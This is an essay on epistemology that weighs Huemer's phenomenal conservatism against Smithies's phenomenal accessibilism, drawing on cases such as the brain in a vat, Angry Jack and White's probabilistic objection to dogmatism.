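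Another objection is that other philosophers can make parallel arguments for their own theories. Someone who thinks that only a certain kind of external evidence justifies beliefs could start from the premise that our beliefs rest on such evidence, and conclude that denying its force is self-defeating. Mizrahi (2014), in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Self-defeat Arguments*, defends this objection against Huemer's reply that the parallel arguments are unsound. According to Beillard, Huemer's reason is that they contain a false and implausible premise. By contrast, Huemer expects you to find it plausible that your belief that 2 + 1 = 3, for example, rests on the appearance that 2 + 1 = 3. Beillard observes that it presumably did not seem that way to Mizrahi. The parallel arguments don't undermine Huemer's if his first premise is true and theirs are false, but then his claim about what beliefs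 rest on needs support from outside the argument.

### Restricted views, background conditions and acquaintance

Even if the argument shows that seemings sometimes provide justification, phenomenal conservatism makes the stronger claim that *every* seeming provides some justification unless something defeats it. BonJour holds an intermediate view, that introspection and intuition provide justification directly but sensory experience does not. This view seems to pass Huemer's test if BonJour believes it because it is intuitive.

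Huemer replies that if a view lets only some seemings justify belief, the feature that sets them apart must not be arbitrary and must help explain why people believe what they do. To illustrate arbitrariness, Huemer invents a theory on which no seeming justifies belief except the seeming that this very theory is true. The theory does not defeat itself, but nobody has any reason to accept the exception.

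BonJour's restrictions are less arbitrary than that. One is that an intuition justifies a belief only after reasonably careful thought. Huemer answers that we value care because we have found that careless judgements are often wrong. If we found instead that thinking too long made our intuitions worse, we would be right to prefer the quick ones. So carelessness is better understood as a defeater, which depends on what we know about ourselves, than as something the basic theory should rule out. BonJour also suggests that further reflection on a mistaken intuition can in principle expose the mistake, while someone having a vivid hallucination may have no such way to discover the error. Huemer replies that we needed the paradoxes and other intuitions, not just reflection, to discover that there isn't a set for every condition.

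A third restriction is that an intuition must present its content as *necessary*. Huemer thinks this restriction fails the condition about explanation. You believe that 1 + 2 = 3 because it seems true, and you would believe it even if you had no concept of necessity. Your belief therefore rests on the mere appearance of truth, which BonJour thinks does not justify any belief.

However, it is doubtful that everything a belief needs to be justified must also help explain why you hold it. Chappell proposes that seemings justify unless their content is "objectively crazy". On this view, if it seems to you that 2 + 2 = 4 and seems equally strongly to someone else that 2 + 2 = 99, only you have justification. The fact that 2 + 2 = 4 isn't crazy is not why you believe it. But this fact may be only a background condition, which must hold for the seeming to justify your belief but isn't part of what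 justifies it. Similarly, a match needs oxygen to light a fire, but we would say that the match started it. Peter Markie has made this objection in print, and some comments on Chappell's post develop it.

Huemer needs at least one background condition too. A seeming justifies a belief only in the absence of defeaters, and as Michael DePaul pointed out, people do not base their beliefs on the absence of defeaters. Huemer's answer, quoted by Beillard, is that the absence of defeaters is only a requirement for justification, while reliabilists treat reliability as part of its *source*. But a reliabilist can also make reliability only a requirement, and say that seemings justify beliefs when they come from reliable faculties.

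Beillard thinks that, on reflection, this reliabilist will have to believe that some of her faculties are reliable. He thinks she can regard that belief as justified only by assuming it is true or by relying on an inference that is invalid by her own standards. But he argues that if this makes reliabilism self-defeating, a similar argument shows that belief in phenomenal conservatism is self-defeating too. Even without that further claim, the point about background conditions means that Huemer's self-defeat argument supports only the conclusion that seemings justify belief under some conditions. To show that the absence of defeaters is the only condition, Huemer has to argue against the proposed restrictions one at a time, as he does with BonJour's.

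Other critics deny that beliefs rest on seemings. In the tradition of Bertrand Russell, foundational beliefs rest on *acquaintance*, a direct awareness of a fact. Acquaintance requires the fact to obtain, whereas you can seem to see a cup that isn't there. John DePoe defends the self-defeat argument's targets by arguing that foundational beliefs may be based on acquaintance rather than appearance. Ali Hasan also rejects the argument in *Phenomenal conservatism, classical foundationalism, and internalist justification* (2013).

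Huemer argues that beliefs generally rest on appearances rather than on acquaintance with facts. You would still hold a belief if things appeared the same to you but you weren't acquainted with the fact, and you wouldn't hold it if you were acquainted with the fact but it didn't appear to you to obtain. Philosophers once believed the false principle about sets because it seemed true, and they could not have been acquainted with a fact that made it true. Huemer infers that when an intuition is correct, the belief also rests on how things seem. He makes an exception for states such as pain, since being in pain plausibly leads you directly to believe that you are. But if the appearance of pain is the pain itself, both theories are right about why you believe you are in pain.

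The first half of the test proves little by itself. A lamp with a backup battery would stay lit if the mains failed, but the mains may still be powering it now. The second half is meant to rule this out, but Huemer concedes that the situation it describes may be impossible, since perhaps nobody could be acquainted with a fact that didn't appear to obtain. If so, the test doesn't show that acquaintance contributes nothing to justification when it is present. The test works better for the cat on the couch, since the cat could clearly be there without appearing to be.

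### Applying the argument to phenomenal accessibilism

Huemer made the self-defeat argument before Smithies developed his theory, so the application to Smithies that follows is not Huemer's own. As it stands, the argument does not count against Smithies's theory, because Smithies accepts that seemings are a source of justification, and on his view Ana's belief about the cup is based on the experience that justifies it.

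Logic is less straightforward. Suppose Ana reads the proof of the logical truth about the chipped cups and comes to believe it. Huemer would say that she believes it because it now seems true. But on Smithies's theory it had probability 1 all along, and following the proof gives her no experience with the presentational force to justify belief. So if Huemer is right about why she believes it, her belief is based on something that isn't a source of justification, and by his second premise it is unjustified. The same would be true of a belief in phenomenal accessibilism itself, if it is based on how the arguments for it seem to the believer.

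Smithies could reply that facts about evidential support are background conditions. When Ana believes that there is a cup, she bases her belief on her experience, not on the fact that such experiences support such beliefs. Huemer must agree, since nobody has to base their beliefs on phenomenal conservatism itself. But in the cup case, Ana has an experience on which to base her belief. A logical truth has probability 1 on *any* evidence, so this probability doesn't identify which part of her evidence she should base her belief on. If any evidence would do, a belief in the logical truth based on a tarot reader's word would be as well founded as one based on a proof.

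A better reply is that belief in a logical truth is doxastically justified when it comes from an ability to reason in ways that respect logic. Ana exercises this ability when she follows the proof but not when she trusts a tarot reader. Huemer can still say that each step convinces her because it seems to follow. But a fallacious proof can convince someone in the same way, and that person lacks the ability, at least on that occasion. On this account, two people might be unable to tell by reflection which of them has the justified belief. Accessibilism permits that because it is a claim about propositional justification. So the self-defeat argument does not refute phenomenal accessibilism, but it shows that the theory needs an account of what a priori beliefs should be based on, which assigning probability 1 doesn't provide.

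### The internalist intuition

Huemer's argument in *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition* uses a thought experiment and doesn't depend on what beliefs are based on. He imagines a brain in a vat that forms beliefs through apparent sense perception, which is wholly unreliable, and clairvoyance, which is highly reliable. Both seem equally trustworthy to the brain, and it has no reason to doubt either. One day it seems to see a dog and has a clairvoyant experience of a purple unicorn grazing in a field, but only the unicorn exists.

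On a simple reliabilist theory, the brain is justified in believing in the unicorn but not in the dog. It could then rationally believe in only the unicorn, while accurately reporting that the two experiences seem alike in every relevant respect and that it accepts one and not the other for no apparent reason. Huemer calls this report the Absurd Speech. He thinks nobody who said or even thought this could be describing a rational state of mind.

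He concludes from the case that if everything seems the same to you in all epistemically relevant respects, you can't be rationally required to take different attitudes. These respects include how clear and firm the appearances are, how well they fit with other appearances, and whether they seem reliable. It doesn't matter that one appearance is of a dog and the other of a unicorn.

Huemer then argues that mentalism fails to capture this principle. Suppose that Sam feels resentment and mistakes it for indignation. The next day he feels real indignation and can't tell the two feelings apart. He was in different mental states on the two days, but if he had justification only on the second day to believe that he felt indignation, he could make an Absurd Speech about his own emotions. So his justification depends on how things seem to him, not on which state he is in. Huemer thinks phenomenal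 conservatism is the natural next step. If appearances determine what you are justified in believing, it is hard to see what could bear on whether p more directly than the appearance that p.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents a related argument that builds on Richard Foley's account of rationality. Foley held, roughly, that it is rational to do what seems, from your own point of view, to be an effective way of achieving your goals. If your goal is to believe truths and avoid falsehoods, and it seems to you that p, with no grounds for doubt, then believing p will seem like a good way to achieve that goal.

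Beillard objects to the Absurd Speech because a report can be irrational even when the state it describes is not. For example, you may have a reasonable belief whose grounds you have never thought about, but you can't report that you hold it for no apparent reason without starting to think about those grounds. This objection helps an externalist deal with unreflective beliefs, but it helps less with Huemer's brain, which has compared its two experiences and found no relevant difference.

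Sam's case matters more for choosing between Huemer and Smithies. Huemer says that the two emotions have different evolutionary origins, causes, effects on behaviour and bases in the brain, but none of these is a difference in how the emotions feel. If they feel exactly the same, Sam's phenomenal evidence need not differ between the two days, and Smithies can agree that Sam has the same justification on both. If they feel different and Sam merely confuses them, then on Smithies's theory his evidence changed overnight, and he had justification to believe that it had. Huemer would find that hard to accept. The case therefore counts against Smithies's theory only if the emotions feel different and we judge that Sam is fully rational despite confusing them.

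The last step of Huemer's argument supports a weaker claim than the global principle. Even if your justification never varies without a difference in how things seem to you, logical truths could still be certain on your evidence without seeming true, a possibility that the strong principle already excludes.

### Simplicity

The global principle has the advantage of simplicity. It would explain with one rule why perception, memory, intuition and inference can all justify belief, and why Vicki is justified in her vat and Norman is not. In *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*, Smithies acknowledges these attractions but argues that the simplicity is a vice. It comes from modelling all justification on perception, and he thinks this gives the wrong results for introspection, logic and beliefs about one's own justification. If he is right about those results, simplicity cannot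 save the global principle, because it can only decide between theories that fit our judgements about cases equally well.

He also thinks his theory is simpler than it looks. It includes one principle about the certainty of introspection, another about logic, and a third about evidential probability. In his view, these follow from the claims that evidence is self-evident and that a priori necessary truths are self-evident, so they are not separate assumptions.

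That unifies the principles about what is certain. But Smithies needs other principles to explain why it is *probable* that there is a cup when there seems to be one, and probable that your desk was bare last night when you believe that it was. These principles don't follow from accessibilism. A perverse theory on which seeming to see a cup makes it improbable that there is one could also satisfy accessibilism, provided that you could always be certain of the perverse probabilities. So Smithies has to take it as a further fact about evidential support that seemings support what they present, and his theory then depends on much the same principle as Huemer's.

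### The argument from access

Smithies's general argument for his conception of evidence uses the notion of a *luminous* condition. A condition is luminous if, whenever you are in it, you are in a position to know that you are in it. The argument has three steps.

1. Justification is luminous: you are always in a position to know what you have justification to believe.
2. Justification is luminous only if your evidence is luminous.
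3. Your evidence is luminous only if it consists of phenomenally individuated facts about your current mental states.

It follows that your evidence consists of such facts.

The second and third steps are plausible because accessibilism conflicts with the rival view that whenever you really see a cup, your evidence includes the fact that there is a cup. Ben is looking at a hologram that looks to him exactly as Ana's cup looks to her. There is no cup, so his evidence includes no such fact. If the evidence he does have makes it 0.95 probable that there is a cup, then accessibilism implies that it is *certain* on his evidence that this probability is 0.95. Anything in his evidence would have probability 1, so it is also certain on his evidence that the fact that there is a cup is not part of it. If he can also be certain of the rival view, he can work out that he is not really seeing a cup.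 A hologram could then never fool a rational person, which is obviously false.

The phenomenal conception avoids this problem. Ana and Ben both have as evidence the fact that it seems to them that there is a cup, and both can be certain of it. According to Smithies, contingent facts generally cannot make themselves certain in this way, but some facts about the mind can.

Smithies supports the exception with an argument about rationality. Suppose an experience made it probable that there is a cup but left it uncertain whether you were having the experience. You might then have justification both to believe that there is a cup and to doubt that you have justification to believe it. He thinks nobody can have justification for that combination of attitudes, and this is also his main reason for accepting the first step. The discussion of higher-order evidence covers whether he is right.

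As Smithies notes, the argument about rationality applies only to mental states that provide evidence, so we can't use it alone to determine which mental states are luminous. If unconscious representations provided evidence, the same reasoning would imply that they were luminous too. To exclude them, Smithies needs the separate observation that we plainly cannot know about them just by having them. This seems right about the early stages of vision. Timothy Williamson has argued that hardly any conditions are luminous, even phenomenal ones. His objection concerns introspection and, if correct, would undermine the whole argument from access.

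### Whether conservatism undercuts its own motivation

Smithies claims in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism* that the argument from access is the best reason to think that evidence is phenomenal. But he argues that it gives phenomenal conservatives no reason to restrict evidence to *seemings*, since imagining a cup is just as luminous as seeming to see one. The global principle also implies that justification isn't luminous. If it seems to you that you lack justification for a belief when you in fact have it, the principle will often support the mistaken belief that you lack it. Smithies concludes that conservatism undermines its own best motivation. On this point he cites Hasan, who explored how hard it is to combine the two views.

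A phenomenal conservative who does not accept accessibilism can answer that conservatism has other motivations. The self-defeat argument does not rely on accessibilism. Huemer's argument from the Absurd Speech doesn't either, at least on the surface, because it concerns what someone can rationally do when two things seem alike and does not require that you can always work out what you are justified in believing. Smithies replies that judgements about cases need theoretical support to survive conflict with other judgements, and that accessibilism provides the best support. Huemer could say that his principle about sameness of appearance provides the theoretical support needed.

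Smithies has some evidence that Huemer wants more than this. He quotes a passage from *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition* in which Huemer writes that a rational person should be in a position, on reflection, to approve their own attitudes as justified. But the passage continues with a weaker alternative, that the person at least should not be in a position where they would or should disapprove of them. This requirement is much weaker than accessibilism, since you could meet it by having no view about whether you are justified and no reason to form a negative one. Huemer also finds it plausible that you can become aware of the *conditions* that justify you, such as its seeming to you that p, but being able to notice a seeming is different from being able to know how much support it gives.

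So a conservative can decline the argument from access and still have another argument. The weaker requirement is still a problem for the global principle, because it can seem to you that you shouldn't hold a belief whose content also seems true. Huemer accepts that there is something irrational about keeping the belief in that situation, and he tries to explain why by appeal to defeaters.

### Bergmann's dilemma

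In a 2006 book against internalism, Michael Bergmann posed a dilemma for philosophers who say you must be aware of whatever justifies your belief. He distinguished strong awareness, in which you also take what justifies your belief to be relevant to whether the belief is appropriate, from weak awareness, in which you don't.

Suppose that justification requires strong awareness, and that Ana's experience justifies her belief about the cup. She must take the experience to be relevant to her belief, and presumably she must be justified in doing so. Something else must provide that justification, and she must justifiably take this further thing to be relevant too. The regress never ends, and since nobody has infinitely many such beliefs of increasing complexity, nobody is justified in believing anything. Requiring only that Ana could form these beliefs doesn't help much, because the later ones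 would be too complicated for any human to grasp.

Now suppose that weak awareness is enough. Then Ana could be aware of her experience without seeing that it had anything to do with cups. From her point of view, it would be an accident if her belief were true, just as it would be an accident from Norman's point of view if the President were in New York. That is why internalists denied that Norman's belief was justified. Bergmann concludes that an awareness requirement is either impossible to meet or pointless.

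Huemer avoids the first horn by rejecting the requirement. He gives a version of the regress himself, crediting Richard Fumerton and William Alston, as a reason to reject the view that you must actually be aware of whatever justifies you. On his view, Ana needs to have a seeming, but she doesn't need to be aware of it or have any opinion about it. The second horn is harder for him to avoid. DePoe argued along similar lines that phenomenal conservatism conflicts with a central motivation for internalism.

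Huemer can point out that Norman only finds himself with a belief, whereas the cup is presented to Ana as really there. From her point of view, something supports her belief, even if she has never thought about experiences or reasons. If we also require her to appreciate its relevance, we are requiring strong awareness again, and the regress returns.

BonJour's demand for what he calls a *metajustification* is similar. He objected that Huemer gives no reason to think that beliefs based on appearances are likely to be true. In *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*, Huemer replies that it begs the question to demand such a reason for each belief, since the point of calling a belief foundational is that it can be justified without one. He notes that BonJour gives the same reply in defence of intuition. If the demand is instead for a general reason to think that most appearances are correct,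 Huemer says he has one, because when he thinks of examples, most of them seem to him to be correct. This reason relies on phenomenal conservatism, but Huemer argues that it would be unfair to forbid that, since we have no reason to assume that even the *correct* theory of justification could pass such a test without relying on itself. That is a fair defence against the charge that his theory has a special defect, but it would not persuade anyone who doubted the theory.

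Smithies can't drop the requirement, because accessibilism implies that whenever you have justification to believe something, you also have justification to believe that you have it, and so on without end. But the regress he accepts is less demanding than the one Bergmann describes. If it is 0.95 probable on Ana's evidence that there is a cup, then it is certain on her evidence that this is 0.95 probable, certain that this is certain, and so on. Justification at every level depends on what Ana's evidence is and what it supports, not on the level above. And because every level above the first has probability 1, uncertainty doesn't accumulate. Ana doesn't have to form any of these beliefs, because the theory is about propositional justification.

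She could not form most of them if she tried. Smithies says that evidential support is not limited by your capacity to respond to your evidence, so this is no objection to the hierarchy. But it does make the phrase "in a position to know" harder to justify. Byrne observes that an infant without the concepts to think about its own experience is not in a position to know propositions about that experience, in the usual sense of being able to find out by reflecting or paying attention. Adults likewise do not seem to be in a position to know propositions at the thousandth level of the hierarchy. Smithies can say that the evidence is there whether or not anyone can use it. But the more he relies on this reply, the less his theory explains what is wrong with Norman's belief from Norman's own point of view.

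### Keeping one half of the theory

The argument from access connects Smithies's view of evidence with his view of support, but other philosophers accept one without the other. In Smithies (2023), in *Replies to Feldman, Greco, and Malmgren*, he arranges himself and his three critics in a square:

| | Accessibilism | No accessibilism |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence is phenomenal | Smithies | Feldman |
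| Evidence is not phenomenal | Greco | Malmgren |

Feldman's combination is consistent, because the argument from access isn't the only reason to think that evidence is phenomenal. You could hold that Norma and Vicki have the same evidence because that best explains why they are equally justified, and also that people can be rationally unsure how much their evidence supports. A detective might know every relevant fact about her own experience and memory and still have good reason to wonder whether those facts support a case against the gardener.

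Greco (2023), in *Accessibilism without consciousness*, takes the opposite position, which requires denying the third step of the argument from access, that only phenomenal facts are luminous. One could hold that certain states are open to reflection because of their role in reasoning and report, regardless of what it is like to have them. One could also say that when you really see a cup, you can know by reflection that you do. The case of Ben and his hologram makes this second option difficult, because Ben would have to be able to tell from his evidence that he *doesn't* see a cup.

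Malmgren objects to Smithies's account of belief. If beliefs are more than dispositions to make conscious judgements, what you believe may not be a phenomenally individuated fact, and Smithies would lose his reason for counting it as part of your evidence. His conception of evidence would then still cover conscious experience, but not most of what people remember.

### Byrne's case that evidence is knowledge

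Smithies must also resist Williamson's view that your evidence is what you know. If Vicki has less evidence than Norma on that view, and justification depends on evidence, the two need not be equally justified. The simplest argument for Williamson's view is that all known facts are evidence and nothing else is.

In his 2019 book, Smithies objects that the two premises use "evidence" in different senses. Justification-showing evidence includes everything you know, but also false propositions that you have justification to believe, so it isn't limited to known facts. Justification-making evidence leaves out most of what you know and includes facts about your experience that you may not know. Infants and animals, for example, learn about the world from experience without having the concepts to know anything about their experiences.

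Byrne thinks that facts which make a belief justified are not thereby evidence, as his example about brain states was meant to show. That leaves only the justification-showing sense of "evidence", in which Smithies already grants that all known facts are evidence. Byrne then argues that only known facts are evidence in this sense. In his example, a detective has excellent but misleading grounds for believing that the undergardener is the murderer. Byrne says that if she may use this belief's content as a premise, she may also share it with the medical examiner, since pooling evidence is a large part of what evidence is for. But when the butler turns out to be guilty, she will have to take back what she said and admit that it was improper, though excusable. The general argument is that you may assert anything that is part of your evidence, but you may assert only what you know, so your evidence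 includes only what you know.

Byrne's second argument, taken from Williamson, is that we often ask what best explains our evidence, and a falsehood has no explanation. For example, nobody can explain why COVID-19 vaccines don't work, because they do work. Byrne also says that perception gives infants and animals evidence about their surroundings, so they don't need concepts for their own experience.

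The argument from assertion depends on the rule that you may assert only what you know. Many philosophers reject this in favour of the weaker rule that you may assert what you have good reason to believe, and on that rule the detective did nothing improper. Even so, Byrne seems right that a justified falsehood is not evidence in the sense that matters for calculating probabilities. If the detective is 0.95 sure, on her evidence, that the undergardener did it, and independently 0.95 sure that the weapon is in the shed, then the probability that both are true is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. If both propositions were part of her evidence, it would be 1. Smithies's own definition of evidential probability requires a notion of evidence on which justified beliefs don't automatically count as evidence.

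He has such a notion in justification-making evidence, since Byrne's brain-state example is a weak objection when the justifying fact is about an experience. The dispute then depends on how we should describe Norma and Vicki. Byrne allows that false beliefs can be justified in the sense of being probable on the believer's evidence, so he need not say that Vicki's beliefs are unreasonable, but he can't say that she has the same evidence as Norma. If you are confident that the two are *equally* justified, you have a reason to look for their evidence in what they share, which is how things look to them.

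## Perceptual experience as evidence

Huemer and Smithies agree that Ana's experience justifies her belief about the cup. Huemer thinks it does because there seems to her to be a cup, while Smithies thinks it does because the experience makes it probable that there is one. This difference matters little when the experience is ordinary, but it matters more when the experience has a strange content or a bad cause, or when we ask how likely it was, before Ana looked, that her eyes would deceive her.

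Tucker quotes a simple argument from Matthew McGrath for believing what you seem to see. Suppose it seems to you that there is a cup, and you have no evidence that there isn't one or that the appearance is unreliable. Disbelieving would be unreasonable because you have no evidence against the cup. Suspending judgement would also be unreasonable because there seems to be a cup and you have no reason to distrust the appearance, so belief is the only attitude left. Huemer and Smithies can both use this argument, since Smithies accepts weak phenomenal conservatism. But the argument leaves open which feature of the experience makes it a reason for belief.

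### Force, qualia and unconscious perception

Smithies thinks that this feature is presentational force, which distinguishes seeing a cup from picturing one, and that this force is part of what the experience is like. In *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism* he combines the weak principle with *representationalism*, the view that the phenomenal character of a perceptual experience just is its way of representing something with presentational force. It follows that Ana's experience justifies her belief purely because of what the experience is like for her.

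In his 2001 book, Huemer treats *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, as something additional to what the experience represents, whereas Smithies identifies the two. Huemer then asks what purpose qualia serve if the function of perception is to inform us about the world. Smithies objects that Huemer has no answer that would explain why Susan, the super-blindsighter, lacks justification for her beliefs about the blind area. Huemer seems not to have wanted such an answer, since he remarks that awareness without qualia could play the usual role in our knowledge.

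On Huemer's view, whether Susan has seemings about the blind area depends on whether forcefulness has to be felt. If it does, she has no such seemings and no justification from them. If a state can present things forcefully without a felt quality, she may have them. On Smithies's view, her unconscious states may represent an X on her left, but they cannot do so with presentational force, so they give her no justification, however accurate they are.

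Smithies's verdict is clearer, but representationalism is controversial. Some philosophers think two people could represent a tomato as having exactly the same colour even though red things look to one of them the way green things look to the other. Smithies could give up the identity and claim only that force requires consciousness, which is enough for his verdict about Susan. He would then need another explanation of why force requires consciousness.

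On both theories, unconscious perception can affect what you should believe. A slight change around a friend's eyes, which you could not describe, may let you see that she is upset. On Smithies's theory, your visual system's response to that change is not part of your evidence, but the fact that she looks upset to you is. An experience can therefore justify a belief even if you know nothing about its cause. Critics have looked for causes of experiences that make this hard to accept.

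### The walnut tree

In Peter Markie's 2005 example, you look at a walnut tree and it just seems to you that someone planted it on 24 April 1914. Nothing you see suggests a date, and a malfunction in your brain causes the appearance. If you have no reason to doubt the appearance, phenomenal conservatism implies that you have some justification for believing it. Tooley gives a more disturbing example, in which it seems to someone that a certain religion is true and that they should kill everyone who rejects it.

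Huemer replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that any normal person would have defeaters. We know that people can't tell when a tree was planted by looking at it, and that religions conflict. If we remove this background knowledge, the cases become very hard to imagine, and our judgements may just carry over from similar cases in real life, where people who want to kill unbelievers are highly irrational. He adds that having *some* justification for a belief need not be enough to justify acting on it, especially when doing so could kill people.

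The last point makes Tooley's example less alarming, but it doesn't help with the tree. The point about imagination is reasonable, but it also applies to Huemer's own example of a brain in a vat that has a clairvoyant experience of a purple unicorn, which is at least as strange. And Tucker would find it hard to claim that the walnut seeming is impossible. He thinks a seeming can add to his visual image that the woman he sees is his wife, and it is not obvious why one couldn't also add a planting date.

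Smithies can deny that the weak principle applies to either example. A date that pops into your head while you look at a tree is more like a hunch than like Ana's experience of the cup in front of her, because nothing presents the planting to you. The religious conviction is not perceptual. Both objections therefore depend on Huemer's wider notion of a seeming. If some creature saw planting dates as we see colours, Smithies would have to say that its experiences gave it justification. But he already accepts that a clairvoyant with something like a view of the President has justification, and the result seems much less absurd once we imagine a real sense for dates.

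### Angry Jack

Susanna Siegel's best-known case is harder for Smithies. Jill believes, for no good reason, that Jack is angry. When he walks in, her belief makes his neutral face look angry to her, and she takes this as confirmation, without realizing that her belief has affected how he looks to her. Philosophers call this kind of influence on experience *cognitive penetration*. Experiments are needed to find out whether it happens in the way the case requires, but a theory of justification should be correct about possible cases too.

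In *The Epistemic Impact of the Etiology of Experience*, Siegel gives a version in which Jill starts with a fear instead of a belief. She also describes a frightened woman who suspects, without evidence, that there is a gun in her fridge. The woman opens the door to check, and her suspicion makes her seem to see a gun. It would be odd if she could confirm her suspicion in this way.

Siegel calls an experience *epistemically downgraded* if it provides less justification than ordinary experience does. She argues that this happens when the experience comes from the kind of process that would make a belief irrational, such as wishful or fearful thinking. Other influences do not downgrade an experience. In Tucker's example, an expert's knowledge makes a tuatara, a lizard-like reptile, look like a tuatara to her, and this seems to improve her evidence. A drug that makes you hallucinate a jar of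 mustard works in a way that is neither rational nor irrational, so Siegel need not deny that the hallucination justifies you in believing that there is mustard. A downgrade can also affect only part of an experience. Even if Jill's experience of Jack as angry is downgraded, it can still justify her in believing that he is crossing the room and that he *looks* angry to her.

Siegel can therefore agree with internalists that Vicki is justified in her vat and still deny that Jill is. Huemer replies that Jill is justified, and compares her to someone who doesn't know that their own earlier action caused their hallucination. But Siegel thinks the problem in Jill's case is bad reasoning, and an action such as eating the wrong mushroom is not a way of reasoning badly.

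Tucker is a phenomenal conservative, but he admits that the objection has some appeal, especially in the case of Wishful Willy, who sees a yellow pebble as gold because he wants it to be gold. Tucker suggests that Willy's belief is justified but lacks something else that knowledge requires, or that Willy is to blame for having the seeming. But Vicki's beliefs also fall short of knowledge, so the first suggestion doesn't explain why Willy seems worse off than she does. Markie and McGrath object that the two suggestions together don't cover every case. Jill, for example, may be unable to help her fear. Matthew Skene proposes that we rightly criticise the person for seeing what they want to see and wrongly extend the criticism to the belief. Tucker notes that this proposal would need a worked-out theory of when to criticise people and when to criticise what they do.

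Tucker argues in *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too* that other theories have the same difficulty. If he is right, the case is no reason to prefer those theories, but it could still be a problem for all of them.

Conservatives also have a positive argument. Suppose that Tom is in the room too, that he really is angry, and that he and Jack look equally angry to Jill. If Tom's face justified her belief and Jack's did not, she would have to make Huemer's Absurd Speech, saying that she ought to believe that Tom is angry but not that Jack is, although she can find no relevant difference between them.

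Tucker, crediting an objection by Alexander Jackson, thinks this argument proves less than it appears to. A seeming may only *commit* you to a belief, making any other attitude to the question irrational, without justifying the belief. He compares this to the position of someone whose ultimate goal is to eat every rock he finds. Given this goal, walking past a rock is irrational, but the goal is too stupid to make eating the rock rational. Jill may be in a similar "dead end", where believing that Jack was angry, disbelieving it and suspending judgement would all be irrational.

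This would explain both Siegel's judgement and Huemer's, but the comparison with Jill is imperfect. The rock-eater could give up his goal, and someone with an unjustified belief could give up the belief, but Jill can't escape her commitment in this way while Jack still looks angry to her. McCain and Moretti, in *Reflective awareness, phenomenal conservatism, and phenomenal explanationism*, also object that philosophers define rational commitment as a relation between beliefs and similar attitudes, which can be justified or unjustified, whereas a seeming can't be either.

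Siegel's objection applies fully to phenomenal accessibilism. Jill's experience is visual and has presentational force. On Smithies's theory, her evidence includes the facts that she has this experience and this fear, but not the fact that the fear caused the experience. She therefore has the same justification as someone equally fearful who sees a really angry face. Smithies cannot adopt Siegel's principle, because it would reduce Jill's justification in a way she could not detect by reflection. A mentalist who rejects accessibilism could adopt it, since the fear and its influence are both within Jill's mind. The version in which Jill starts with a belief is even more awkward for Smithies. He thinks that beliefs make their contents somewhat probable by default, so unless Jill has a defeater, her evidence made it somewhat probable that Jack was angry even before she saw him.

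### White's probabilistic objection

In *Problems for Dogmatism*, White (2006) uses probability theory to object to dogmatism, which here means phenomenal conservatism restricted to perception. The objection applies even when nothing is wrong with the experience. White argues that the appearance that you have hands justifies you in believing that you do only if you have independent justification to deny certain alternatives, such as that surgeons have replaced your hands with plastic replicas.

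Let H be the proposition that there is a hand in front of you, E that there seems to be one, and F that there is no hand but there seems to be one. Suppose that before you look, P(H) = 0.5, P(E | H) = 1 and P(F) = 0.01. When you look and learn E, you rule out the possibility that there neither is nor seems to be a hand, and you divide P(H) and P(F) by P(E), which is 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51.

| Possibility | Before you look | After you learn E |
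|---|---|---|
| There is a hand and there seems to be one | 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 ≈ 0.98 |
| There is no hand but there seems to be one (F) | 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.51 ≈ 0.02 |
| There is no hand and there doesn't seem to be one | 0.49 | 0 |

The experience strongly supports H, whose probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.98. But the probability of not-F falls from 0.99 to about 0.98. It can't rise, whatever numbers we choose, because F entails E, so P(F | E) = P(F) / P(E), which can't be smaller than P(F). The experience is what you would expect if F were true, so it can't count against F. And since H entails not-F, H can't end up more probable than not-F was at the start.

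The experience therefore cannot be what first supports not-F. This matters because conservatives hope to answer the sceptic by starting from how things look. For example, you might reason that there is a hand here, so you are not looking at a fake. If White is right, the experience can make you confident of the premise only if you were already at least as confident of the conclusion. If P(F) had been 0.4 before you looked, the probability of H would have risen only to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56.

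### Conservative replies

According to Luca Moretti's survey article *Phenomenal Conservatism*, Nico Silins accepts the mathematics but replies that a necessary condition for justification need not be part of what provides it. Even if you can't have justification for H without already having some for not-F, it doesn't follow that your justification for H is *based* on your justification for not-F.

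Ralph Wedgwood tries to explain where the justification for not-F comes from. Before looking, you can suppose that there seems to be a hand. If seemings justify, you may conclude under that supposition that there is a hand. You can then drop the supposition and conclude that if there seems to be a hand, there is one. In standard logic, this conditional is equivalent to not-F. On this account, you have justification for not-F in advance because seemings justify, and their power to justify does not depend on your already having that justification.

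This reply suits weak conservatism better than the global principle. On the global principle, you have justification before you look to believe not-F only if it seems true to you, and someone who has never thought about fake hands has no such seeming. So a global conservative would have to deny that evidential probabilities measure justification, at least for propositions a person has never considered.

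Other conservatives want to change the probability theory. Standard probabilities don't distinguish between having evidence that F is false and having no evidence about F. James Pryor proposes a measure on which your support for a proposition and for its negation can add up to less than 1. Before you look, both F and not-F could then have little support, and looking could raise the support for not-F. Brian Weatherson uses ranges of probabilities for a similar purpose. Tucker points out that there are independent reasons for such changes, since Jonathan Weisberg has argued that the standard rule for learning from evidence can't represent purely undercutting defeaters. But a conservative who adopts a new measure still has to defend it in other applications, where the standard one works well.

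Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, denies that White's objections show any conflict between dogmatism and the standard theory. The calculation describes someone who becomes certain of E, a proposition about their own mind. But the experience itself presents H. E follows from F, so it can't count against F, whereas H is incompatible with F. Moretti concludes that we can't assume that having the experience supports the same things as learning that you have it.

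### Building the prior into evidential support

Smithies can't use Moretti's reply, because on his own theory the evidence is the fact that there seems to be a hand, and this fact has probability 1 whenever you have the experience. He can't easily change the probability theory either, since his derivation of accessibilism uses it. So he has to accept that not-F was highly probable before you looked. If Ana's evidence makes it 0.95 probable that there is a cup, then before she looked, it was at least 0.95 probable that she would not have a deceptive experience of a cup.

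His principle that undefeated seemings are probably correct builds this result into evidential support. Ana needs no evidence about holograms, and she doesn't use not-F as a premise. The prior probability is part of what makes her experience support the belief that there is a cup.

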